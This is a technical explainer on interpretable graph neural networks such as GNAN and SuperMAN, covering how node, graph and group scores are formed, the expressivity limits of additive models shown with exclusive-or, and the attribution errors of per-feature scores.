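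Removing the bias from the node scores requires a separate term that varies between graphs. In one experiment with artificial data, Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues could move the constant part of every node's score into a single constant for the graph only because all their graphs had 12 nodes. In GNAN, the term can differ even between graphs of the same size, because it also depends on the distances between nodes. An average F of 0.5 contributes 2.45 in the path a–b–c but 2.25 in a triangle. AMIGA sets the zero point by centring its functions on their averages over the training data.

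### Feature, distance and joint effects

Because GNAN multiplies ρ by the shape functions, a score also combines several kinds of effect. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 3 + x and ρ(u) = 2 + u, where x is a feature and u is the converted distance:

(2 + u)(3 + x) = 6 + 2x + 3u + xu

The product is the sum of a constant (6), a part that depends only on the feature (2x), a part that depends only on the distance (3u) and a joint part (xu). For a node's effect on itself, u is 1. If x is also 1, the product is 12, which a heatmap would show. If x were 0, the product would still be 9, so only 3 of the 12 come from the feature being 1 instead of 0.

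The split also depends on which feature value we treat as neutral, so there is no single correct "distance effect" until we choose one. If we choose x = 1 and write x′ for x − 1, the same product becomes 8 + 2x′ + 4u + x′u, and the part that depends only on distance changes from 3u to 4u.

A reader who has both curves can choose a reference and do this expansion by hand to recover the separate effects from GNAN's product, which weakens the objection. The more serious restriction is that the same ρ scales both effects. If the difference between nitrogen and carbon fades to half its size at some distance, the effect of having an average atom there must halve too. In G-NAMRFF, a reader can't separate the effects by multiplying out, because the mixing with neighbours happens inside the shape function.

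### Comparing two scores

All the node scores above are amounts before the final function σ is applied. For a yes-or-no question, they are therefore in log-odds, and a source score of 1.45 multiplies the odds by about 4.3 whatever the rest of the sum is. Its effect on the probability does depend on the rest of the sum, as in the patient example. The path has a predicted probability of 95% with both a and c, 81% without a's contribution, and 50% without either. Removing the same score lowers the probability by 14 percentage points if it is removed first and 31 if it is removed last, so converting scores to probabilities brings back the dependence on order that the additive model was meant to avoid. In Ex-GraphRAG, the scores are even less directly related to the answer. Kor Sade and colleagues describe them as exact parts of the encoder's output, which then goes through further layers and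 a language model.

To compare two scores, a reader needs to know the direction of summing, the zero point, the scale, and whether the scores are from before or after the sigmoid. The disagreement about nitrogen in Mutagenicity shows why. GNAN's bar for nitrogen is the value for one atom, before any distance weighting and relative to an arbitrary bias. Reddy and colleagues add up each atom type's contributions across many molecules, so common atoms can get large totals. G-NAMRFF's curves also need not be zero where a feature is absent, so atoms with no nitrogen nearby may still add to nitrogen's total.

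The meaning of a score's sign also depends on which class is labelled 1. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues note that label 1 in their version of the data means *non*-mutagenic, so the −0.40 that a nitrogen atom's type contributes in one of their examples counts towards mutagenicity. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues read positive values as mutagenic. If their model predicted label 1 as stored in the same dataset, its bars would mean the opposite of what the paper describes, and nitrogen's slightly negative bar would agree with the other two models and with chemistry. Checking the label in the training code would show whether this possible explanation is correct.

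## How are whole graphs and groups of graphs scored?

GNAN takes one graph at a time, but many records are easier to describe as several graphs. For example, a patient's file may hold results from seventeen kinds of laboratory test, each with its own dates. SuperMAN takes a set of graphs and scores each one separately unless the designer groups it with others.

The model has two names. The version that Bechler-Speicher and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026, with Andrea Zerio as first author, calls it SuperMAN. Earlier versions call it GMAN, as does *Graph Mixing Additive Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues, 2025), a short workshop paper on the same method.

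### Medical records as sets of graphs

In the Crohn's disease task, each graph holds one person's results for one kind of test. An edge leads from each result to the next, so the graph is a path, but the model measures distance in time, not in edges.

The usual approach forces all the tests onto a shared timeline. Suppose a patient has two tests for C-reactive protein (CRP, a sign of inflammation) in January and another in June, plus one haemoglobin test in March. A monthly grid for the two tests from January to June has twelve cells. The two January results share a cell, and nine cells are empty until some method fills them with estimates. SuperMAN needs no estimates, because it represents the same record as a three-node graph for CRP and a one-node graph for haemoglobin. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues argue that filling in values can also hide useful information, since the gaps between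 tests may be informative about the patient.

However, the model uses time only as a gap between two nodes in the same graph. If one patient's CRP and haemoglobin became abnormal in the same week, and another patient's became abnormal two years apart, both patients could get the same prediction. Putting both tests in one subset would not change this. To distinguish the patients, the designer would have to add the date, or something like it, to each node's features.

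### From a set of graphs to an output

The prediction takes four steps:

1. The designer divides the graphs into subsets, with each graph in exactly one. A subset with only one graph is a singleton.
2. An encoder called ExtGNAN, an extended version of GNAN, turns each graph into d numbers, where d is the number of features per node.
3. For a singleton, these d numbers are the subset's representation. For a larger subset, a further network called a DeepSets module combines the encodings of its graphs into d new numbers.
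4. The model adds up the representations of all the subsets and then adds up the d entries of the result.

With Φ_i for everything that happens to subset S_i in steps 2 and 3, this is:

output = Σ_i Σ_c [Φ_i(S_i)]_c

All the graphs in a subset share one encoder, and each subset has its own. With seventeen tests, a model has seventeen encoders if the tests are ungrouped and seven if they are grouped into seven subsets. Grouping two tests lets the model combine them freely, but it also makes them share their shape functions and their distance function. Grouped and ungrouped models differ in both respects, so a difference in accuracy could come from either.

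Sharing a network could be restrictive for tests with different units and normal ranges. The training settings of the earlier GMAN versions include learned codes for the type of test and its unit. These codes are presumably extra node features, which would let a shared network treat two kinds of test differently.

### Inside the encoder

ExtGNAN works much like GNAN. For a group of features F, node j's representation is a weighted sum over all nodes w in the graph:

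[h_j]_F = Σ_w ρ(t_w − t_j) · ψ_F(the features of w in F)

The graph's encoding is the sum of its nodes' representations. ρ is applied directly to t_w − t_j, the difference between the times of nodes w and j, which is negative when w is the earlier node. GNAN instead first converts each distance to a number between 0 and 1.

The main change is ψ_F, a shape function that can take several features together, as in the M-GNAN variant. Such a function could represent the interaction between age and heart rate in the earlier patient example, but the two features would no longer have separate scores.

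ψ_F returns as many numbers as it takes in, which could mislead a reader. Suppose that it returns 0.3 in the position for age and 0.5 in the position for heart rate. Both numbers depend on both features. In a singleton only their total affects the prediction, so a function that returned 0.8 and 0 would predict exactly the same. The pair has a joint score of 0.8, and the 0.3 says nothing about age.

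A joint score is more useful than separate scores when the individual features mean nothing to a reader. In the fake-news data described below, this applies to 768 of each user's features, which are numbers a language model produced from the user's past tweets.

### Combining the graphs in a subset

Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues introduced the module for larger subsets in *Deep Sets* (2017). It passes each element of a set through one network, f, adds up the results and passes the total through a second network, g. In SuperMAN the elements are the encodings h_G of the graphs in the subset:

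subset representation = g(Σ f(h_G))

The module adds the graphs together before applying g, so their order does not affect the result. According to *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), this form can represent every function that ignores the order of its elements if the possible elements are countable. For sets of a fixed size with a continuous range of values, it can approximate every continuous function of this kind as closely as desired.

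These results assume that the total in the middle can hold enough numbers. According to *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019), p numbers are enough for continuous functions of up to p elements. SuperMAN's total holds d numbers, one for each node feature. The guarantee would therefore not cover a subset of six tests whose nodes had only one feature, the measured value. The codes for test type and unit would make d larger, so this may not matter much in practice.

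The graphs have no separate scores because of the network g. If g returned its input unchanged, each graph would add its own f(h_G) to the output, and a reader could report that value as the graph's score, as usual. The nodes would still have no separate scores, because f is nonlinear and acts on a total that already includes every node in the graph.

The module receives only the finished encodings, so it can represent an interaction between two graphs' totals but has no access to individual results. In a group of two tests, for example, it cannot represent the combination of a specific high value in the first test and a specific low value in the second, except through their effect on the totals.

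### Which scores exist

The available scores depend on the subset that a graph belongs to:

| Part of the input | Graph in a singleton | Graph in a larger subset |
|---|---|---|
| Single feature | Own score, unless it belongs to a feature group | None |
| Feature group | One joint score | None |
| Node | Own score | None |
| Graph | Own score | None |
| Subset | Same as the graph's score | One joint score |

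A larger subset's representation still has d entries, one in the position of each feature. Like the 0.3 above, these entries are not feature scores, because each can depend on every feature of every graph in the subset. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues add the entries up and report only the total.

A graph's score is the sum of its nodes' scores. The total is the same for source and receiving scores, so a reader who only needs to know how much each kind of test mattered can use either.

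The zero point is also less of a problem. A graph with no nodes has an encoding of zero, so a singleton test that the patient never had contributes nothing. If we added 1 to every CRP score and subtracted 1 from every haemoglobin score, the predictions would change for anyone who had had only one of the tests. The zero is therefore fixed, but it means "never tested" rather than "normal", and a long series of healthy results can score far from zero. For a larger subset the zero is not fixed in this way, because g may return a nonzero value even when its input is zero.

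Graph scores depend on how often the patient was tested, because the encoder adds up contributions from pairs of nodes without averaging. If every result has feature terms adding up to 1 and counts fully towards itself and all later results, three tests give a score of 6 and six tests give 21. The learned ρ can reduce this effect by fading with time, but a high score could still mean very abnormal results, many tests, or both.

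Frequent testing may well be a warning sign, since doctors order more tests for patients who seem ill. But a clinician would want to know whether the score reflects the test results or the number of tests. For the Crohn's task, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues sampled healthy controls by age so that they had about the expected frequency of blood tests. This should reduce the difference in testing between patients and controls, though people with early symptoms probably still have more tests than others of the same age. Reporting the number of results next to each graph's score would help clinicians interpret it.

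### A worked example

Suppose three graphs, A, B and C, are each encoded as a single number. A and B form one subset, and C is a singleton. A's encoding is 1 and B's is 2. If f leaves its input unchanged and g(s) = s², the subset {A, B} scores (1 + 2)² = 9.

| Graphs present in the subset | Subset score |
|---|---|
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 4 |
| A and B | 9 |

A alone would give 1 and B alone would give 4, which leaves 4 of the total 9 that belongs to neither. If we add A first, A gets 1 and B gets 8. If we add B first, B gets 4 and A gets 5. Averaging the two orders gives A 3 and B 6. This average is the Shapley value, a common rule for dividing a joint result, but it is a convention we have added, not something the model computes. In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang describe a mismatch between a group's score and the sum of its members' scores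 as an attribution conflict.

C's encoding is 0.7, the sum of its two nodes' contributions, 0.5 and 0.2. The output is 9 + 0.7 = 9.7, and the full explanation has three numbers: 9 for the subset {A, B}, and 0.5 and 0.2 for the nodes of C.

If A's encoding rises from 1 to 2, the subset's score rises from 9 to 16, a change of 7. If B's encoding were 0, the same change in A would add only 3. C contributes 0.7 in each case. If all three graphs were singletons, the original encodings would give 1 + 2 + 0.7 = 3.7 and every node would have its own score, but A's effect could no longer depend on B. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues base their expressivity theorems on this kind of dependence.

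### Choosing the groups

Nothing in the method determines the subsets, so the designer has to choose them. For the Crohn's task, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues compared six ways of dividing the seventeen tests:

| Grouping | Subsets | Tests that keep their own score |
|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 17 | All 17 |
| Biological function | 7 | Platelets, haemoglobin, iron |
| Standard diagnostic panels | 6 | None |
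| Clustering of the tests' effects | 14 | 12 tests |
| Broad categories | 6 | Faecal calprotectin |
| Mostly pairs | 10 | Platelets, haemoglobin, bilirubin |

The biological grouping puts six measures of white blood cells in one subset, because the proportions of cell types matter as well as their counts. CRP and faecal calprotectin, a stool protein that indicates gut inflammation, form another subset. Folate, vitamin B12 and vitamin D are together because the gut absorbs them in different places, so the pattern of deficiencies may show where the disease is. The last subset contains three markers of liver function. Iron and haemoglobin are closely related but remain separate, since iron can fall before haemoglobin does.

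The clustering groups tests whose effect curves in an earlier model seemed to complement each other. For example, it paired lymphocytes with iron. This method requires training one model before choosing the groups for the next.

Medical knowledge narrows the choice of groups but doesn't settle it. For intensive-care patients, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tried grouping signals by biochemical pathway and by organ system, and both are reasonable. The first grouping puts blood pH in a subset with only bicarbonate, while the second also includes carbon dioxide and breathing rate in that subset. Neither gives any of the 36 signals its own score. To predict deaths in hospital, they instead grouped only seven signals related to breathing and kept the other 29 as singletons, because they judged that no other signals were connected closely enough to benefit from grouping.

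Bechler-Speicher and colleagues treat the grouping as a hyperparameter, a setting that the designer tunes by hand by comparing the performance of the resulting models. The grouping also determines which scores the finished model can provide, whereas settings such as the number of layers usually affect only accuracy. For Crohn's disease, they chose the biological grouping, which had the highest accuracy of the six, so fourteen of the seventeen tests have no individual score. One of these is faecal calprotectin, probably the test a gastroenterologist would ask about first.

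A doctor who wants separate scores for CRP and faecal calprotectin would need a second model that keeps them apart. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained such a model to produce their noise curves for single tests. Its scores are exact, but they explain its own predictions, not those of the more accurate model. If the two models disagree about a patient, the second model's explanation could be irrelevant to the more accurate model's prediction.

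It might be better to decide first which tests need their own score. A designer could ask the doctors, put each of those tests in its own subset, and then tune the grouping of the rest. Seventeen tests can be divided into subsets in about 83 billion ways, and Bechler-Speicher and colleagues report six, so there are many left to try. A grouping that keeps faecal calprotectin separate might be just as accurate as the biological one. Two of the five alternatives in the table keep it separate, but both also differ from the biological grouping in many other ways, so they don't show how this one change would affect accuracy.

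Another option is to learn the groups during training, as *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues) does for groups of features. This removes the manual search for groups but gives the designer less control over which parts get a joint score.

### Scoring the spread of a news story

The fake-news task shows how to use the method when the graphs have no fixed identity. GossipCop contains 5,464 news stories that fact-checkers labelled real or fake. Each story has a tree with the article at the root and the users who retweeted it below. The users' features include their profiles and numerical summaries of their past tweets and comments.

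Bechler-Speicher and colleagues split each tree into directed paths from its origin, each following one route by which the story spread. In medical data, the graph for CRP means the same thing for every patient, but the third path in one tree has no particular relation to the third path in another. Giving each path its own encoder would therefore make no sense.

They therefore use only two encoders. Many of the pieces contain just one node, and these go into a single subset, where a DeepSets module combines them non-linearly. All the longer paths share the other encoder, but the model only adds up their results, so their nodes keep their own scores. Sharing an encoder doesn't by itself make nodes lose their scores, although both happen together in the medical groupings.

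The available explanation therefore depends on the shape of the tree. Most users can have their own score if the story spread through long chains of retweets. But if the tree has mostly single-node pieces, most of the explanation may be one joint score, and the model provides no exact way to tell which of those users made the story look fake.

Splitting a tree into paths also duplicates some nodes. Suppose an article reaches user u, and v and w both retweet it from u. User u then appears in both paths, article–u–v and article–u–w. Each copy of u has its own score, and u's total contribution is the sum of the two. A drawing that showed only one copy would understate the importance of users whose retweets branch out widely, who are likely to be among the most interesting.

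### The cost of a set of graphs

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues give SuperMAN's computational complexity as O(m · K · n²), where m is the number of graphs, K the number of feature groups and n the number of nodes per graph. Computation grows linearly with the number of graphs because the model never compares nodes from different graphs, but quadratically with the number of nodes because the encoder processes every pair within a graph.

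For example, a patient with 20 results for each of 17 tests has 17 × 20² = 6,800 pairs. Putting all 340 results into one graph would give 115,600 pairs, 17 times as many. Adding a new kind of test with 20 results adds only 400 pairs, but doubling the number of results for every test would quadruple the total to 27,200. Even 27,200 pairs is small next to the 389 million in PubMed, so medical records are unlikely to be too large for the method unless a device takes a measurement every few seconds.

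A program can partly avoid the factor K when it scores a whole graph. It first adds up each node's weights towards all the others, which takes n² steps once, and then multiplies each node's sum by its shape-function values for each feature group. This reduces the work to about n² + K · n steps per graph.

For very long series, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues suggest masking ρ so that it covers only some of the pairs. If each result counted only towards itself and the next five, the patient above would have at most 2,040 pairs, and the computation would grow linearly with the number of results. The scores would remain exact for the masked model, but a result from several years ago could affect the prediction only through itself and the few results directly after it.

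## What can a model not represent if every part has its own score?

A sum of separate scores cannot represent a rule in which one part's effect reverses depending on another part. The standard example is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues use it in their proofs that SuperMAN is strictly more expressive than GNAN (Theorem 3.1) and that grouping graphs makes SuperMAN strictly more expressive than keeping each graph in its own group (Theorem 3.2). The proofs correctly show that the richer model can represent a function the simpler one can't. They don't show that it can also represent every function the simpler model can, and as the paper defines the models, it can't.

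### Exclusive-or between two features

Take a graph with one node and two features, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. GNAN adds one term per feature. Let a and b be the first feature's term when x1 is 0 and 1, and let c and d be the second feature's term when x2 is 0 and 1. To compute exclusive-or, the sum must be above some threshold τ in exactly two of the four cases:

| x1 | x2 | Exclusive-or | Requirement |
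|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | a + c < τ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | b + c > τ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | a + d > τ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | b + d < τ |

Adding the first and last inequalities gives a + b + c + d < 2τ. Adding the middle two gives a + b + c + d > 2τ. These contradict each other, so no choice of shape functions works, however large the networks are. The sigmoid doesn't help, because it never changes which of two sums is larger. GNAN can get at most three of the four cases right.

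ExtGNAN, the encoder in SuperMAN, can put both features in one group and use the shape function

ψ(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2

which returns 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four rows. The two features then have only a joint score.

An additive model can represent some interactions if it only has to make a yes-or-no decision. For example, "both features are 1" works with a = c = 0, b = d = 1 and a threshold of 1.5. An additive model could therefore flag the right patients even if a fast heartbeat were dangerous only for older people. But it would get the size of the risk wrong, because in any sum of separate terms, the values for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as those for (1, 0) and (0, 1). For "both features are 1", these totals are 1 and 0, so an additive model can't reproduce the exact values. The same is true of every other interaction.

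The same argument applies to the features of two different nodes. Suppose two-atom molecules are harmful if they contain one carbon and one nitrogen atom, but harmless if both atoms are the same. If carbon adds p to GNAN's output and nitrogen adds q, correct classification requires 2p < τ, 2q < τ and p + q > τ, which is again impossible. Grouping features doesn't help here, because ψ receives the features of only one atom at a time.

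### Exclusive-or between two graphs

In Theorem 3.2, two graphs each have a single node with one feature, x1 in one graph and x2 in the other, and the model has to compute the exclusive-or of x1 and x2. If both graphs are singletons, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues write the output as φ(x1) + φ(x2). They use the same φ for both, although SuperMAN gives each singleton its own encoder. This slip doesn't affect the result, because two different functions lead to the same four inequalities as before.

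If the graphs form one subset, the DeepSets module can compute exclusive-or with f(x) = x and g(s) = s(2 − s). The sum s is 0, 1 or 2, and g maps these values to 0, 1 and 0.

Grouping removes the limit only within a subset. If we pick one test from each of two subsets and hold the rest of the record fixed, the output is again a sum of two separate terms, so the inequalities still apply. In the biological grouping of the seventeen blood tests, 22 of the 136 pairs are in the same subset. The model cannot represent exclusive-or for the other 114 pairs, such as CRP with haemoglobin.

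### What grouping takes away

The proof of Theorem 3.2 doesn't show that the grouped model can represent everything the singletons could, which strictly greater expressivity also requires.

A counterexample is x1 − x2. Two singletons can compute it, because one encoder can return x and the other −x. A group can't, because its graphs share an encoder and the DeepSets module ignores their order. Its output is therefore the same for (1, 0) and (0, 1), whereas x1 − x2 is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. Each model can represent a function that the other can't, so neither is more expressive.

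Adding node features that label the type of test solves the problem in this example, and earlier versions of SuperMAN seem to include such features. If the labels are +1 and −1, the model can multiply each result in the group by its label and add the products.

Labels alone still don't let the group copy every pair of singletons, because its graphs also share one distance function, ρ. Suppose that CRP and haemoglobin each have two results, a month apart and equal in value. With separate encoders, the model could weight the two CRP results equally but give the earlier haemoglobin result twice the weight of the later one. If the earlier result then rose slightly, the later one would have to fall by the same amount for CRP, and by twice as much for haemoglobin, to keep the output unchanged. A group can't meet both requirements, because ρ depends on the time gap and not on the test, so the ratio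 that leaves the encoding unchanged is the same for both tests.

Theorem 3.2 does hold if the singletons share one encoder, as in the notation of the proof. The functions f and g can then return their inputs unchanged, which gives the plain sum φ(x1) + φ(x2). The longer paths in the fake-news task already share an encoder, so they meet this condition. For blood tests, the theorem would hold after a small change to the model that gives every graph its own encoder, even within a subset, and lets only the DeepSets module mix them. As SuperMAN stands, a coarser grouping may not be able to do everything a finer one can.

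### Does SuperMAN contain GNAN?

Theorem 3.1 has a similar gap, because ExtGNAN also changes how the model weights distances. GNAN divides each weight by n_ij, the number of nodes at the same distance from the receiving node. The published definition of ExtGNAN omits this division, and ρ can't reproduce it, because ρ receives only a distance and the count depends on the rest of the graph. Grouping features doesn't contribute to the gap, since a function of two features can always return two separate terms.

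Two four-node graphs show the difference. One is a square. The other is a triangle with a fourth node attached to one corner. All nodes have the same features, and we give ExtGNAN the same edge distances that GNAN uses. The table counts pairs in both directions and includes each node paired with itself:

| Graph | Pairs at distance 0 | Pairs at distance 1 | Pairs at distance 2 | Nodes with another node at distance 2 |
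|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Triangle with extra node | 4 | 8 | 4 | 3 |

Without the division, ExtGNAN's output depends only on the number of node pairs at each distance, which is the same for both graphs, so it gives them the same output. GNAN can give them different outputs. If ρ is 1 at distance 2 and 0 otherwise, and each node's feature terms add up to 1, GNAN outputs 3 for the triangle graph and 4 for the other. The triangle graph's output is lower because its extra node has two nodes at distance 2, and the division gives each of them half the weight.

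Without the division, ExtGNAN can also represent functions that GNAN cannot. For example, GNAN gives the same output for a ring of five nodes and for that ring with an extra edge between two non-neighbouring nodes, whereas ExtGNAN can count the extra edge. GNAN's outputs match because in both graphs every node has at least one node at distance 1, at least one at distance 2 and none further away. By the printed formulas, then, neither model can represent everything the other can.

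The simplest fix is to keep the division as an option. The M-GNAN implementation in PyTorch Geometric divides by the count unless the user turns the setting off, and it reduces to the original GNAN when every feature has its own group. Because it can also compute exclusive-or by grouping features, M-GNAN is strictly more expressive than GNAN.

### Different graphs with the same distances

These models cannot distinguish some graphs from each other, however the designer groups features or graphs. One example is the earlier pair of six-node graphs from Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues, K3,3 and the triangular prism. In K3,3, the nodes form two rows of three, and each node has an edge to all three nodes in the other row. The triangular prism is two triangles with an edge between each pair of matching corners.

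| Graph | Nodes at distance 0 from each node | At distance 1 | At distance 2 | Triangles in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K3,3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Triangular prism | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

In GNAN, every node in either graph has a reach of ρ(1) + ρ(1/2) + ρ(1/3), so the output is this reach times the sum of the nodes' feature terms. The two graphs therefore get the same output whenever they contain the same collection of node features. Feature groups change only the feature terms, and a DeepSets module can't separate two graphs with identical encodings.

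Additivity only partly explains this failure. If all the nodes have the same features, an ordinary message-passing network also fails to separate the graphs, because every node receives three identical messages in every round. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues point out that G-NAMRFF can't separate them in this case either.

When nodes have different features, GNAN does worse than message passing. If two nodes of K3,3 have the value 1 and the other four have the value 0, GNAN's output is the same whether or not the two nodes with value 1 share an edge. A graph convolutional network averages each node's value with those of its neighbours. One round of this gives ½, ½, ¼, ¼, ¼ and ¼ if the two nodes share an edge, and ½, ½, ½, ¼, ¼ and 0 if they don't. A non-linear function applied to each value can then produce different totals. GNAN never combines the features of two nodes in this way, so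 it can't use the fact that they are neighbours.

An appendix theorem in *SuperMAN* seems to contradict this, but it is false as stated. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues state that if the distances fit a tree, the model can learn a ρ that converts the table of distances into a table of edges. Their proof shows that the distances determine the tree, and it gives a procedure for rebuilding a path from them. But that procedure compares several distances, whereas ρ receives only one at a time. Suppose a patient has tests on days 0, 1, 2 and 4. The tests on days 0 and 2 are two days apart, and so are the tests on days 2 and 4, but only the second pair is consecutive. ρ(2) would have to be 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second, so no ρ can produce the table of edges.

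The model doesn't keep the full table, even where ρ can recover every edge. In K3,3 and the prism, setting ρ to 1 at distance 1 and 0 elsewhere picks out exactly the edges, but the sum keeps only the number of edges at each node.

### How wrong do separate scores have to be?

The exclusive-or proof shows that an additive model must fail somewhere, but not by how much. You et al. measure the error of separate scores by removing features from an input or adding them to an empty one. Their models compute Σ θ_i(x)·h(x_i), where the coefficient θ_i can depend on the whole input. Such a model can output the right answer for exclusive-or because its coefficients can combine the features. The removal and addition tests check whether its scores also predict how the output changes when features change.

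Let α_i be feature i's score at one particular input x, and let f* be the true function. To remove a feature, we set it to zero. The deletion error for a set of features S is

| f*(x) − f*(x without S) − Σ α_i |, summed over the features i in S

The total deletion error adds this up over all possible sets. As an example, take f* = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1):

| Features removed | True drop | Drop predicted by scores of 1 and 1 | Drop predicted by scores of ½ and ½ |
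|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total error | | 1 | 1 |

No other scores do better. The true single drops add up to 2 and the true joint drop is 1, but the scores always predict a joint drop equal to the sum of the predicted single drops, so the three errors must total at least 1. If we instead give the pair one joint score of 1, which is lost whenever either feature is missing, there is no error.

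For a product of d features, You and colleagues derive a lower bound by linear programming. They calculate it for up to 20 features and conjecture, from a fitted curve, that it grows exponentially. The growth can be proved directly. Since all the features play the same role, equal scores are at least as good as any others, which leaves only one number to choose. For even d, the best choice is 2/d, and the total error is then the number of ways to choose d/2 features from d, minus 1:

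| Features | Possible deletions | Smallest total error | Average error per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 251 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 184,755 | 0.18 |

The total error grows exponentially with the number of features d, but so does the number of possible deletions, and the average error eventually falls roughly in proportion to 1/√d. The bound in You et al. implies that some deletions must go wrong, but not that the typical error grows as features are added. Their conclusion that models with per-feature scores are fundamentally unable to model high-dimensional data therefore seems too strong.

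The insertion error instead starts from an input of all zeros and adds features. For a product of all the features, scores of zero are right for every set except the full one, so You et al. use a sum of two products that share some features. The smallest example is x1·x2 + x2·x3 at the input (1, 1, 1). Adding x2 alone has no effect, and neither does adding x1 and x3 together, but adding all three raises the function to 2. The scores for the first two sets must add up to the score for all three, so the errors on these three sets total at least 2. With scores of 0, 1 and 0 for x1, x2 and x3, the errors over all possible sets total exactly 2, so no other scores can do better.

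Two groups, {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}, each with a score of 1, reduce the error to zero. You et al. prove more generally that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups for zero insertion and deletion error. This result is of limited use for SuperMAN, because the groups here overlap at x2 and SuperMAN's subsets can't overlap. SuperMAN would have to put all three features in one group, with a single score of 2. The number of groups can also become unmanageable, because a polynomial in 20 yes-or-no features can have more than a million terms.

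### Interactions of higher order

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, provide a scale between fully separate scores and one joint score. They define an additive model of order n as a sum of terms that each depend on at most n features:

f(x) = Σ f_S(x_S), over all sets S of at most n features

An ordinary generalized additive model has order 1. Exclusive-or has order 2, because its formula includes the product x1·x2.

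Each order has its own version of the exclusive-or problem. For example, a rule might return 1 when an odd number of three yes-or-no features are 1. Of the eight possible inputs, four have an odd number of ones and four have an even number. Any two features take each combination of values exactly once in each group. A term that depends on two features therefore has the same total over both groups, and so does any sum of such terms. But to follow the rule, the model would have to score every odd input above the threshold and every even input below it, which would make the totals unequal. The model can represent this rule only if all three features are in one subset.

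The Shapley value, used earlier to divide a joint score, hides this difference between orders. Bordt and von Luxburg show that it splits every interaction evenly among the features involved:

Shapley value of i = f_i + ½ Σ f_ij + ⅓ Σ f_ijk + …

This is why graphs A and B got Shapley values of 3 and 6 in the earlier example, where each received half of the joint part of 4.

Bordt and von Luxburg define Shapley values of order n, which keep interactions visible by scoring sets of up to n features as well as single features. They prove that these scores recover the terms of any additive model of order n or lower. For this to hold, we must either replace the features outside a set S with random draws from the data, regardless of the values in S, or draw them conditional on those values and assume that all the features are independent.

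For exclusive-or with two independent fair coin flips as inputs, the average output is ½. The scores show how each case differs from that average:

| Input | Exclusive-or | Order 1: x1 and x2 | Order 2: x1, x2 and the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −¼, −¼ | 0, 0, −½ |
| (1, 0) | 1 | +¼, +¼ | 0, 0, +½ |
| (0, 1) | 1 | +¼, +¼ | 0, 0, +½ |
| (1, 1) | 0 | −¼, −¼ | 0, 0, −½ |

With order 1, the score for x1 = 1 can be +¼ or −¼, so it isn't a function of x1 alone and no single curve can reproduce it. With order 2, the pair receives the entire effect if we measure from the average. If we measure from an input of zeros instead, the scores at (1, 1) are 1 for x1, 1 for x2 and −2 for the pair, as in the formula for ψ.

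The theorem gives another reason to prefer source scores to receiving scores in GNAN. If the graph is fixed and each feature of each node counts as a separate input, GNAN's output before σ is an additive model of order 1. The ordinary Shapley value of each input, with random draws for the other inputs, is therefore its term in that model, which is the node's reach multiplied by the difference between f_k(x_jk) and its average. These values are source scores measured from the average.

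A model that can represent an interaction may not need it or learn it well. Bordt and von Luxburg compared four kinds of classifier on four tabular datasets. The additive model without interactions did fairly well, although on the more complex datasets some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which bases its answer on the most similar training examples, relied heavily on high-order interactions but tended to be less accurate than the additive model. High-order interactions are also hard to measure. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard patterns, which generalise exclusive-or to more features and more squares. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. With up to a million samples, they could reliably detect a seven-way interaction but not estimate its size precisely.

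## Can a model gain expressivity and keep node scores?

SuperMAN represents an interaction by merging the parts involved into one group, which then has only a joint score. Other designs add interactions or structural information without merging whole parts of the input. A node keeps its exact score when the model combines the node's features with each other or with the shape of the graph around it, because the result still belongs to that node. If the model combines the features of two nodes non-linearly, the result belongs to both, so neither has an exact score of its own for it.

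### Adding terms for pairs

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, keep one curve per feature and add terms for selected pairs:

output = σ(Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j))

A reader can inspect a pair term as a heatmap with one feature on each axis. In the patient example, a heatmap for age and heart rate could show that a fast heartbeat is dangerous only for older people, and both features would still have their own curves. Pairs can also overlap, so two pair terms can represent the earlier example x1·x2 + x2·x3.

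With d features there are d(d − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 features and 124,750 for the 500 words in PubMed. Lou and colleagues therefore select pairs before fitting them:

1. They fit the one-feature curves and compute the residuals, the part of each target that the curves miss.
2. For each pair, they divide the plane into four quadrants with one cut per feature and predict the mean residual in each quadrant. The pairs whose best cuts leave the smallest squared error rank highest.
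3. They keep the curves fixed and fit full pair terms to the residuals for the highest-ranked pairs.

This ranking detects exclusive-or immediately. The best curves predict ½ everywhere, so the residuals are −½, ½, ½ and −½, and one cut per feature separates the four cases. Finer patterns are harder to detect. On a four-by-four checkerboard with equally common squares, the best pair of cuts removes only a ninth of the squared error.

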